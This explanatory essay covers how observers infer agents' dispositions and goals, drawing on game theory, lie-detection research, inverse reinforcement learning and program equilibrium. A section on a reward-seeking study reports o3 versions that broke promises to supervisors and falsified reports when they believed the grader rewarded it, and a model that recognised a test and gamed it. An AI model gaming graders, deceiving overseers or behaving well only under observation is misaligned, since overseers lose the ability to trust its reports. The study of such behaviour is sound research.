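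Gauthier contrasted two kinds of agent. A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever best serves its interests at the moment of choice, so it defects. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with partners it believes are also constrained maximisers, provided it expects to do better that way than if everybody defected. It defects against everyone else. It need not care about its partners. If agents could see each other's dispositions, two constrained maximisers would get 3 each, while a straightforward maximiser would never get more than 1 because nobody would cooperate with it.

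Gauthier assumed that people are *translucent* rather than transparent, meaning that others can ascertain their dispositions reliably but not infallibly (Ripstein, 1989, *Gauthier's Liberal Individual*). Gauthier's argument therefore depends on how reliably people can read each other's dispositions.

### How good the reading has to be

Gauthier rescaled the payoffs so that exploiting a cooperator is worth 1 and cooperating alone is worth 0. Mutual cooperation is worth u″ and mutual defection u′, with u″ the larger and both between 0 and 1. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the probability that a constrained maximiser fails to recognise a straightforward one, which sees its chance and exploits it. The average payoffs are then:

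| | Partner is constrained | Partner is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained maximiser gets** | pu″ + (1 − p)u′ | (1 − q)u′ |
| **Straightforward maximiser gets** | q + (1 − q)u′ | u′ |

Compared with defecting all round, a constrained maximiser gains rp(u″ − u′) from meeting its own kind and loses (1 − r)qu′ to straightforward maximisers. A straightforward maximiser gains rq(1 − u′) by exploiting constrained ones. Constraint pays if

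rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′ > rq(1 − u′).

Dividing by rq(u″ − u′) and rearranging gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′)).

If u′ = 1/3, u″ = 2/3 and r = 1/2, the first term on the right is 2 and the second is 1, so constrained maximisers must recognise each other more than three times as often as straightforward maximisers deceive them. With these payoffs the threshold simplifies to 1 + 1/r, which falls towards 2 as constrained maximisers become universal and rises to 11 when they make up a tenth of the population. The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier give a similar threshold of 2.5 when r = 1/2.

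The threshold rises without limit as r approaches zero, so an agent surrounded by straightforward maximisers gains nothing from constraint unless it never makes a mistake. But r depends on what everyone else chooses. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objected that Gauthier's argument works only for a single actor who joins a population of people who follow simple rules and don't choose rationally themselves. If p/q is exactly 3 in the example above, everyone has a reason to be constrained when slightly more than half the population is, and a reason not to be when slightly less than half is. Universal cooperation and no cooperation are therefore both possible with the same ability to read people.

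### How well people detect lies

Gauthier's condition does not give values for p and q. The largest body of relevant evidence concerns lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying or telling the truth. The judges met or watched a stranger briefly and had no training, lie detector or other aid. They were right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent usually expected from guessing. They correctly classified 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

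As an illustration, suppose people recognise a constrained maximiser as often as they believe a truthful person (0.61), and fail to recognise a straightforward maximiser as often as they believe a liar (0.53). The ratio of these rates is about 1.15. However, p is the probability that two constrained maximisers both recognise each other, while 0.61 is the rate for one person judging another. Franssen refined Gauthier's model to allow for accidental exploitation, which happens when only one of the pair recognises the other. In the worked example, one then gets 1 and the other 0, an average of 1/2, which is halfway between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. If the two judge independently, each one-sided case counts as half a success, and the individual rate of 0.61 can replace p.

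A ratio of 1.15 is far below 3 and even below 2, so with these payoffs constraint wouldn't be advantageous in any population. It might be advantageous where there is less to gain from cheating. If u″ is 0.95, u′ is 0.1 and nine people in ten are constrained, the threshold is only about 1.07. Poor readers of character could sustain cooperation in such cases, but hardly in the high-stakes dealings where people most want to know whom they can trust.

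The comparison is rough. Judging whether a statement is honest is different from judging a disposition, because someone may sincerely promise to cooperate and later change their mind, or plan to defect without saying anything false. Gauthier was also thinking of people who live among each other, while Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judge already knew the speaker. Neighbours of ten years have seen much more of each other than an experimental subject sees of a speaker in a few minutes.

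Experimenters have also usually shown judges equal numbers of truths and lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines the effects of this practice using Bond and DePaulo's data. If nine in ten statements were true and judges kept the same habits, their accuracy would rise to about 60 per cent, while somebody who believed every statement would score 90 per cent.

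Most of these experiments also leave out the contest between liar and listener. Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, point out that researchers have mostly studied surface cues such as facial expressions and pauses, and paid less attention to whether the lie itself was plausible. In their game, a sender made a report that a receiver could accept or challenge. A bigger lie earned more if the receiver believed it, but was easier to spot. Senders adjusted their lies to what they thought the receiver believed about the world, even when they knew that belief was false. Receivers considered what the sender stood to gain. So a better model of other people's minds helps both liars and listeners.

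Whether a more capable observer would detect lies much better than people do depends on why people do so badly. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) offers two explanations: people may rely on the wrong cues, or liars may not give off many valid ones. There is evidence for both. People strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent, and Oey and colleagues describe the cues in people's manner as weak and unreliable, though people rely on them anyway. An observer that knew which cues to ignore would improve on human judges, but it could not extract information that a liar's face and voice do not contain. Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, so an honest person with a lot at stake may look like a liar.

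Some psychologists think average scores hide a few people who are really good at detecting lies. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman found a minority of psychotherapists who quickly recognised lies about feelings, and police officers who readily recognised lies about crimes. Bond and DePaulo disagreed, and devised a way to estimate how widely scores would vary on an infinitely long test. On a short test, some people will look like experts by luck. If a thousand people guess on ten statements, about eleven will get at least nine right.

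### Predicting a partner's choice

In 1993, the economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan came closer to testing Gauthier's assumption by asking people to predict what a partner would do when that partner had a reason to mislead them. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) describes the design and several attempts to repeat it. Ninety-nine participants talked for 30 minutes in groups of three strangers, knowing that each would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other two. They could promise to cooperate, but nothing enforced the promises. The payoffs were $3, $2, $1 and nothing, three times those in the worked example. Each participant predicted both partners' choices, making 198 predictions in all.

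About 74 per cent of the choices were to cooperate. When players expected cooperation, they were right 81 per cent of the time. When they expected defection, they were right 57 per cent of the time, although only 26 per cent of choices were defections. It follows that players expected cooperation from about 89 per cent of the cooperators and 60 per cent of the defectors. They were plainly reading something about their partners, but most defectors still fooled them. The ratio of those two rates is about 1.5, while Gauthier's threshold for these payoffs, with 74 per cent of the population constrained, would be about 2.4, though one choice in a laboratory doesn't establish a disposition.

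Sparks and colleagues combined this experiment with two earlier replications and three experiments of their own. They found that the odds of a player predicting cooperation were 2.19 times as high for partners who cooperated as for partners who defected. The 95 per cent interval was wide, from 1.34 to 3.57, and one of their three experiments found no ability to predict cooperation. If players expect cooperation from 60 per cent of defectors, odds 2.19 times as high mean that they expect it from about 77 per cent of cooperators, a ratio of about 1.3. Sparks and colleagues excluded players who openly said they would defect, because partners always believed them.

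People predict each other's choices less well when they talk without knowing that a game will follow. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in threes for ten minutes before telling them about the game. The students predicted 109 of 206 choices correctly, against the 108.1 expected by chance. Having no reason to put on an act could have made them easier to read, but they also had no occasion to make promises or discuss the game, and such talk may have helped players in the other experiments predict each other. The students seem to have based their guesses on their own choices, since 87 per cent of their guesses about how a partner would treat them matched how they chose to treat that partner.

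Cooperators did worse still in an experiment by Myagkov and Orbell, reported in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, in which players sat in view of one another and chose whom to play with. In two runs, 18 and 22 per cent of the players who had never cooperated in the opening games were chosen by more than one player, compared with 12 and 3 per cent of the most cooperative players. When Myagkov and Orbell auctioned partners, the players who never cooperated also tended to attract higher bids. Only 13 of 132 people in one run and 14 of 102 in the other cooperated much to begin with, so the figures for cooperators rest on small numbers. Still, the results provide no evidence that free choice of partners lets honest people find each other.

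### The arms race between reading and faking

Biologists have a reason to expect that neither side will win this contest for good. In 1984 John Krebs and Richard Dawkins described animal signals as the product of *mind-reading* and *manipulation*. A dog has to bare its teeth before it can bite, so a rival that notices the teeth can get away in time. Once rivals respond to bared teeth, a dog can drive them off without intending to bite. This favors rivals that see through the bluff, which in turn favors dogs that bluff more convincingly. The race slows when both animals benefit from accurate reading. Krebs and Dawkins expected signals in those cases to become inconspicuous and take little effort, since the receiver is already looking for them.

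Scrutiny also takes effort, and Myagkov and Orbell cite Frank's 1988 argument that animals and people should put more effort into it when cheats can do more harm. Because checking takes effort, some cheats would survive in the earlier trust game. Suppose the modeller can give up 0.2 points to learn for certain whether its target is honest or a cheat. When most targets are honest, checking gains it 1 point each time it meets a cheat, because it declines and gets 1 instead of 0. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if cheats make up more than a fifth of the population. Below that share, the modeller does better to trust everyone without checking. A cheat then earns 5 while an honest target earns 3, so cheating can spread until checking is worthwhile again.

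Manson and colleagues note that such an arms race could produce much cooperation with occasional exploitation. But Myagkov and Orbell point out that either ability could outpace the other, and they suggest that the large reward for successful cheating may have favoured the manipulators.

In his 1976 foreword to Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Robert Trivers argued that if natural selection makes animals good at spotting deception, it should also favour some self-deception, since a deceiver who is unaware of its own motives won't betray them through signs of nervousness or guilt. A man who sincerely believes he will repay a loan will pass any test of sincerity, even if he has never repaid one before, so the lender would do better to look at his record. Self-deception therefore defeats modellers that look for a gap between what a person believes and what they say, but may not defeat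 those that infer goals from conduct. It also has a drawback for the deceiver, which has to make plans with a false picture of itself.

### Faking the disposition, and keeping it

An obvious objection to Gauthier is that an agent would do better still by seeming constrained and then defecting, which earns 1 rather than u″. With a perfect disguise, a straightforward maximiser would be as likely as a constrained one to win a partner's trust. The ratio of the two rates would then be 1, so his condition would not be met. Its threshold is always above 1, because exploiting a cooperator is worth more than cooperating with one.

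Gauthier denied that constrained maximisation was only a clever disguise. He argued that translucent people cannot fake a disposition well enough to benefit from it, and that constrained maximisers have every reason to become better at detecting fakes. But straightforward maximisers have just as much reason to improve their disguise. Ripstein doubted that public behaviour could be a reliable guide to motives that people gain by hiding, especially as Gauthier himself held that an agent's preferences cannot simply be read off its behaviour. The laboratory results favour Ripstein, at least for strangers who have just met. On Gauthier's account, people are also protected only as far as they can read others. Towards someone who reads others badly, q is high and a self-interested agent has little reason to restrain itself. This problem becomes acute when only one side can simulate the other.

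Perfect reading may not solve the problems caused by imperfect reading. *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* argues that complete transparency of decision procedures is logically inconsistent. Suppose Row's rule is to cooperate exactly when Column will, and Column's rule is to cooperate exactly when Row won't. Whatever Row chooses, Column's rule requires the opposite choice, which breaks Row's rule. The two players can't both act on correct readings of each other, for much the same reason that a predictor can't correctly tell Scriven's avoider what the avoider will choose. If both players use Row's rule, there is no contradiction, but mutual defection satisfies the rule as well as mutual cooperation does.

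One way out is to make cooperation depend on the partner's disposition instead of its act. The disposition then needs a definition that isn't circular, which computer scientists later achieved with programs that search for proofs about each other. Another way out is to give up full transparency. *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* presents a consistent model of partial transparency that yields conditional cooperation, but it rejects the idea that evolution could supply the transparency by giving cooperators a visible mark. Manson and colleagues explain that even if such a mark is harder for defectors to produce, any mutation that let them produce it as easily as cooperators do would spread.

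Transparency may also fail to deter free-riders when more than two people are involved. Sobel's *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* describes a Prisoner's Dilemma among three agents who can all see one another's dispositions. Two are constrained and the third, called Level, is straightforward. The constrained pair know that Level will defect, but they still get 3 each by cooperating. If either gave up constraint, the other would too, and with everyone defecting they would get only 2 each. So they keep cooperating, and Level openly takes advantage of both.

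The deepest objection is that even if the disposition is worth having, an agent may have no reason to act on it. *Two Gauthiers?* (MacIntosh 1989) considers an agent who moves second, after its disposition has already led its partner to cooperate. If the agent can then drop the disposition, it gets 5 by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating. Defecting is then rational by Gauthier's own definition, which says that a rational choice is whatever best satisfies present preferences. A partner who foresees this won't cooperate in the first place.

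Gauthier could reply that the disposition is permanent. MacIntosh accepts that acquiring a permanent disposition may be rational, since only that would reassure a partner. But it would then work like a mechanism that forces the agent to act against its preferences, and he doubts that such acts are rational or voluntary. He prefers to think of the constrained maximiser as someone who has come to value cooperating with people who share that value. If this value adds 3 to the payoff from mutual cooperation, that payoff rises to 6, while exploiting the partner still brings 5, so the agent prefers to cooperate. But the agent is then not constrained, and its choice is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

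A modeller would need to look for different things in these two versions of the constrained maximiser. If the agent values cooperation, an accurate model of its goals is enough to show that it will keep its word. If a mechanism makes it keep its word against its wishes, a modeller who knew only its goals would wrongly predict betrayal. To predict correctly, the modeller would also have to find the mechanism and check that the agent could not switch it off.

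## Inferring goals from behaviour, 2000 to 2026

Someone who keeps promises because they value doing so may act exactly like someone whom a mechanism forces to keep them. Computer scientists face the same difficulty in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted to model how people and animals learn and to give machines goals learned from experts. A goal is often a much shorter description of behaviour than a list of actions.

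In the usual set-up, an agent moves between *states*, such as the squares of a maze. Its action in each state determines the probability of each next state. A *reward function* represents the agent's goal by giving a number to each state or move, and a *discount factor* between 0 and 1 sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it acts. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible under a given reward function, while the inverse problem is to work out the reward function from the policy.

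Ng and Russell noted that infinitely many reward functions may fit the same policy. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any policy, because no action earns more than another.

### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Some of this ambiguity is only a matter of units. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of an agent whose rewards in four states are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An agent with these rewards would behave identically in every possible environment, so a modeller loses nothing by confusing the two.

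Reward functions that produce the same behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour in another. Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps a second square, *y*, is also rewarding, but less so, and the agent passes through it when this takes no extra steps. If someone then moves the walls so that *x* is eleven steps away and *y* only four, an agent that values both squares may go to *y*, while one that values only *x* will still head for *x*. A modeller that has seen only the original maze cannot tell which the agent will do.

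### Planners and rewards

The work described so far assumes that the agent pursues its reward perfectly, but people make mistakes, many of them systematic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a modeller could learn about an agent without knowing how rational it was. They described the agent as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and errors. The agent's behaviour is then p(R).

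Even if a modeller already knew an agent's whole policy and could predict its every act, it would still have to work out which planner and reward function had produced that behaviour.

An office worker might order salad when he chooses lunch in the morning but cake when he chooses at the counter. Every row below fits this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward for salad | Reward for cake |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 to cake when it is in sight, then picks the higher | 3 | 2 |
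| Reverses the sign of both rewards, then does the same | −3 | −2 |
| Picks salad in the morning and cake at the counter, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |
| Picks the higher | 1 in the morning, 0 at the counter | 0 in the morning, 1 at the counter |
| Picks the lower | −1 in the morning, 0 at the counter | 0 in the morning, −1 at the counter |

In the first row he prefers salad but gives in to temptation, since cake at the counter scores 4 against 3. A canteen manager who wants to help him should then hide the cake. If the second row is right, he would be better off with cake at every meal. If the third is right, it doesn't matter what he eats. In the fourth he already gets what he wants, and in the fifth he always gets the opposite.

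Watching him in more situations doesn't solve this. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves every choice the same, in any environment.

When many explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. Any pair that fits the behaviour can generate it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. But the last three rows can be written down with little more than the policy. The third is a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward, and the fourth gives a reward of 1 for following it. These odd explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. The second row needs only a couple of minus signs more than the first, so a preference for simplicity doesn't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

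This part of the argument holds for any programming language in which such small changes are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that the sensible explanation is much more complicated than the odd ones, because it has to include the strength of each bias in each case. For example, it has to account for why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They supported the conjecture with evidence that people disagree about what counts as a mistake, but did not prove it.

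People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they go wrong, and that they could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone. David Lewis's Principle of Charity is one such assumption. A modeller could have such assumptions built in, but they might work badly for a target that is not much like a person.

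All five rows predict the same lunches as long as the worker stays as he is, but they can disagree once his planner changes. If he learns to ignore what is in sight, the first row predicts salad at the counter, while the fourth still predicts cake. To predict how an agent will behave once it becomes more capable, a modeller therefore has to separate the agent's goal from its planner, even if the modeller's forecasts have been perfect so far.

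### Moving to a new environment

Even if the modeller knows how the target plans, unlimited data from one environment may fit several reward functions, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. One reason is *shaping*, which adds rewards that later penalties cancel. For example, one reward function might give a courier nothing for passing through a depot, while another gives 9 for arriving and takes away 10 for leaving one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss counts as 9 and cancels the gain, so both functions imply the same routes. With a discount factor of 0.5, the loss counts as only 5, so the second function predicts detours through the depot.

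Chance can also hide differences in goals. Suppose a commuter takes a bus that is on time 90 per cent of the time, instead of a walk worth 8 to him. The ride may be worth 10 to him whether or not the bus is on time. Or it may be worth nothing when the bus is on time and 100 when it is late, because he then misses a meeting he hates. Both explanations give the ride an average value of 10. If the bus becomes punctual 95 per cent of the time, the average under the second explanation falls to 5 and he should walk. With more extreme numbers, a smaller improvement in punctuality would be enough to change his choice.

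In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) extended their earlier work on these problems. They studied three common *behavioural models*, which are assumptions about how an agent's policy follows from its reward. In one the agent is perfectly rational, and in the other two it is noisy. Under all three, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, but this ambiguity does no harm if the modeller uses the inferred reward in the environment where it was learned. There is no such guarantee in other environments. After any change in the discount factor or in the probabilities that govern the environment, however small, two reward functions that fit the same behaviour can be the maximum distance of 1 apart, on a scale where 0 means that they rank all policies alike.

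A modeller can also start from a false assumption. Skalse and Abate found that the noisy model most researchers use tolerates a wrong guess about how noisy the agent is. But if the modeller is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the environment, none of the three models can guarantee an error below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider very large.

These are worst cases, and the theorems do not show how often they occur. Skalse and Abate also showed that small errors in the observed policy can produce large errors in the inferred reward, but their proof relies on agents that hardly care about anything. They think such agents are unlikely. They cite an experimental study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors, but better models reduced them.

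Most models of how people discount assume that each further step of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion, but experiments suggest that people weight a reward t steps away by something more like 1/(1 + t). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person deciding whether to buy a gym membership that costs 1. Exercising a step later has a value of −16 and brings benefits worth 30 a step after that. Beforehand, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. An observer who assumed the standard kind of discounting would have to conclude that this person enjoys paying for a membership. Skalse and Abate proved that even an observer with the right behavioural model generally can't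 learn enough from such agents to work out which policy would best serve their goals.

False beliefs cause a similar confusion. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that an inferred reward may include the effects of beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. A driver who avoids a bridge because she wrongly thinks it is closed will look like one who dislikes bridges.

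### Bayes' rule and the patient thief

None of these agents was trying to mislead anyone. The shop assistant who plans to rob the till is different, because he pools until the night the owner is away. Bayes' rule says how much the owner can learn from his work record:

odds of honesty after the record = odds before × P(record if honest) / P(record if thief).

Suppose the owner starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the assistant is honest. If the thief imitates an honest man perfectly, any record is equally probable from either of them. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so after a thousand days of good work the odds are still 9 to 1, however intelligent the owner is.

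A more capable observer does have an advantage if a dishonest agent imitates an honest one imperfectly. Suppose a thief working as an assistant gives himself away on one day in a hundred, perhaps by looking too long at the owner's safe, and an honest assistant never does. The thief's chance of getting through 500 days without a slip is less than 1 per cent. A clean record of that length multiplies the odds that the assistant is honest by about 150, but only for an owner who would have noticed a slip.

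Then the owner goes away for a night. If an honest assistant leaves the money alone with probability 0.99 and the thief with probability 0.05, an untouched till raises the odds that the assistant is honest from 9 to 1 to about 178 to 1. An empty till makes them more than 10 to 1 against. The owner may lose the money, but learns more from this one night than from the thousand days before it, because the two goals call for different acts for the first time.

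### Choosing the situation

The owner might do better to arrange a test that takes fewer resources. Amin and Singh showed that by choosing the target's environments, a modeller can remove all the ambiguity about the target's rewards except their units and which reward counts as zero.

The method begins by finding the agent's favourite state. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. Many pairs fit into one environment, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. The experimenter finds the least preferred state in the same way. The agent then chooses between staying in a third state and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. If the best state is worth 1, the worst 0 and the third 0.3, the agent accepts a 50 per cent chance of the best, which shows that the third state is worth at most 0.5. It refuses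 a 25 per cent chance, so the third state is worth at least 0.25. Ten such choices locate the value to within a thousandth, and the experimenter can test all the states at once.

Few experimenters have this much control. Amin and Singh also tried a version in which the modeller could only add walls to a maze of 100 squares. Rewards went up to 10, and the best method that used a single maze still had a largest error on any square that averaged more than 5. They therefore chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. A modeller that only wants to predict behaviour may need less. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof from 2022 that data from sufficiently different environments can support predictions in new ones even if the reward itself remains partly unknown.

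In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) applied the idea to agents that respond to each other, such as rangers and poachers. The difficulty is that agents with different goals can behave the same way until the others change what they do. Suppose the rangers patrol the north of a park on a random half of the days. One poacher gets 8 from hunting there on a day without a patrol and nothing on a day with one. Another doesn't care about patrols and always gets 4 there. Both average 4 in the north and can get 3 in the south, so they will hunt in the north equally often while the patrols stay the same. If the rangers start going north every day, the first poacher will mostly move south and the second will not.

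Bergerault and colleagues proved that in some games a modeller that keeps to one policy cannot learn enough to choose its best policy reliably, however long it watches the target. Their algorithm varies the modeller's policy to learn only the parts of the target's reward that affect this choice. The modeller's loss from choosing badly shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of interactions, so halving it takes about four times as many. The researchers also proved that no method can improve much on this rate.

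Their poachers always respond according to their real rewards, apart from some random noise. A more cunning poacher of the first type might keep hunting in the north during the trial. He would earn 3 less a day while it lasted, but if the rangers decided that patrols didn't deter him and stopped, he would then earn 8 a day instead of 3. A chosen test therefore lowers the target's reward for pooling during the test, but a target that expects a large enough reward later may still pool. Amin and Singh's agents don't pool either, because they act optimally in every maze as if it were the only one.

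### Changing what the target believes

A model that behaves well only in tests is a practical problem for AI developers. During reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This might produce a model that does what its developers intend, or a *reward-seeker*, which does whatever it believes the grader rewards. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

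Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changed to match (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). Stating the new belief in a prompt was unreliable because the model might recognise a test. In one such case, GPT-5.5 recognised the set-up and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer. The researchers therefore trained the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts written as if the new belief were true. These documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI acting on that information, so the model had no example of the behaviour to copy.

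One new belief would not have been enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and starts to use it, it may have inferred that users like it too. The researchers therefore trained two copies. One learned that the grader preferred a style and that another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure was

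gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the other party prefers it.

A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of about zero, and one that always sided with the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points.

The researchers first tried this on models they had trained to please a particular party. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured party for all three models. On three other sets of tasks, it did worse with the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that model rather than to the method. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also supplied two models that it had trained to cheat on programming tests. After that training, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points to 86 for one model, but only from 2 to 15 for the other.

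The main experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Each version had 36 retrained copies, covering three coding styles and every pairing of four parties. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. Their preferences between the other parties changed much less.

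The researchers then studied honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

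In each case the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The 87 per cent figure shows that much of the late version's honesty depended on what the model thought would score well. An observer who saw only the 9 per cent figure might have thought that version fairly honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

This is good evidence that a modeller can separate some pooled goals without waiting for a disaster. It comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the extra training may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a more capable model might notice an implanted belief and hide its response. The method still leaves some goals pooled. One model may have the grader's approval as its final goal, while another seeks approval to avoid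 being modified before it can pursue something else. Both would follow the grader in this experiment, so telling them apart may require evidence from inside the model.

### What the modeller knows beforehand

A target pools when it behaves the same way whatever its goals. Under Bayes' rule, an observer can also improve a forecast about such a target by starting from better prior odds. An owner who knows that only one assistant in a hundred steals should start at 99 to 1 that a given assistant is honest. If the assistant pools perfectly, those odds still hold, but the owner can't learn from its behaviour whether this particular assistant steals.

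Knowing how an agent was made can indicate which goals it is likely to have. Training favours AI models that score well, so goals that lead to high scores are more likely to survive it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a family of possible motivations centred on doing well in training and evaluations, and argues that the misbehaviour of current systems increasingly fits it. But several motivations in this family would have led to high scores. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that people who worry only about models that want reward itself overlook related motivations that are at least as plausible and carry different risks. Knowing the training process therefore rules out many goals that simplicity alone would allow, but still leaves several possible.

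### Whether the modeller needs the one true goal

A modeller that only has to make a decision can sometimes do so without settling which goals an agent has. For example, a lender doesn't need to choose between two interpretations of Karl that give the same forecast about a loan. Even when the goals that fit the evidence lead to different acts, the modeller can look for acts that none of those goals would lead to.

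*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out when observers can predict what an AI will do in a new environment from its behaviour in one where it has learned the true effects of its actions. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and observers know that it wants the best average outcome for its patients. The patients then start taking another drug, which gives all of them a blood-pressure level that only 40 per cent had before. Two accounts of how the disease works fit everything the AI has seen. In one, the first treatment would now succeed 20 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent. In the other, the first would succeed 80 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. Observers can't tell from the AI's behaviour which account it has learned, so they can't rule out either choice. A modeller can therefore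 know a target's goal and still be unable to predict its choice, because it doesn't know what the target believes.

The result changes if the new situation resembles the old one more closely. Suppose 90 per cent of patients already had the blood-pressure level in question. Of all patients given the second treatment, 85 per cent had that level and recovered. Of all those given the first, only 30 per cent did. Only the other 10 per cent's response to that level is unknown. Even if all of them recovered with the first treatment and none with the second, the first would succeed 40 per cent of the time and the second 85 per cent. An AI that wants its patients to recover will not choose the first treatment, whatever else it believes. Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* if observers can rule out at least one of its options in this way. This may be enough for a regulator if the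 option ruled out is the dangerous one.

It helps less with the shop assistant. An honest man and a thief would behave the same way on every ordinary day, and differently only on the one night that matters to the owner. If the till holds £1,000 that night, odds of 9 to 1 that the assistant is honest mean an expected loss of up to £100, so it is cheaper for the owner to pay £20 to have the money taken to the bank. The owner can then predict that nobody will rob the empty till, but still doesn't know whether the assistant is a thief.

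## Programs that read each other's code, 2004 to 2026

The shop owner can only watch the assistant and draw conclusions. If both were computer programs, each could analyse the other's code before acting. Researchers have studied the Prisoner's Dilemma under this rule since the 1980s. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and outputs a move. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* for a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one. In some of these equilibria, both programs cooperate even though they play only once and no court can enforce a promise.

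### Cooperating with an exact copy

The simplest program that achieves this only compares texts. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). It cooperates if the partner's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots earn 3 each. CliqueBot defects against any other program, which then earns at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because nothing earns more than 1 against a program that always defects.

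CliqueBot's cooperation breaks down very easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself that differs only by a comment, which has no effect on what the program does. Two players who wrote the same rule in different programming languages would also get 1 each. A player could give the program a list of acceptable partners, but would then have to do all the reasoning about them beforehand.

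### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot can cooperate with programs it has not encountered before. It searches for a formal proof that its partner will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects if it doesn't. The proofs start from the standard axioms of arithmetic, which can express facts about programs once each program is encoded as a number. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied a version that checks every possible proof of up to *k* characters and then stops, so it always reaches a decision.

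Two FairBots cooperate with each other, provided *k* is large enough. This is surprising because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, which seems to create an endless regress. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95 per cent guessed that the search would run out and the programs would defect.

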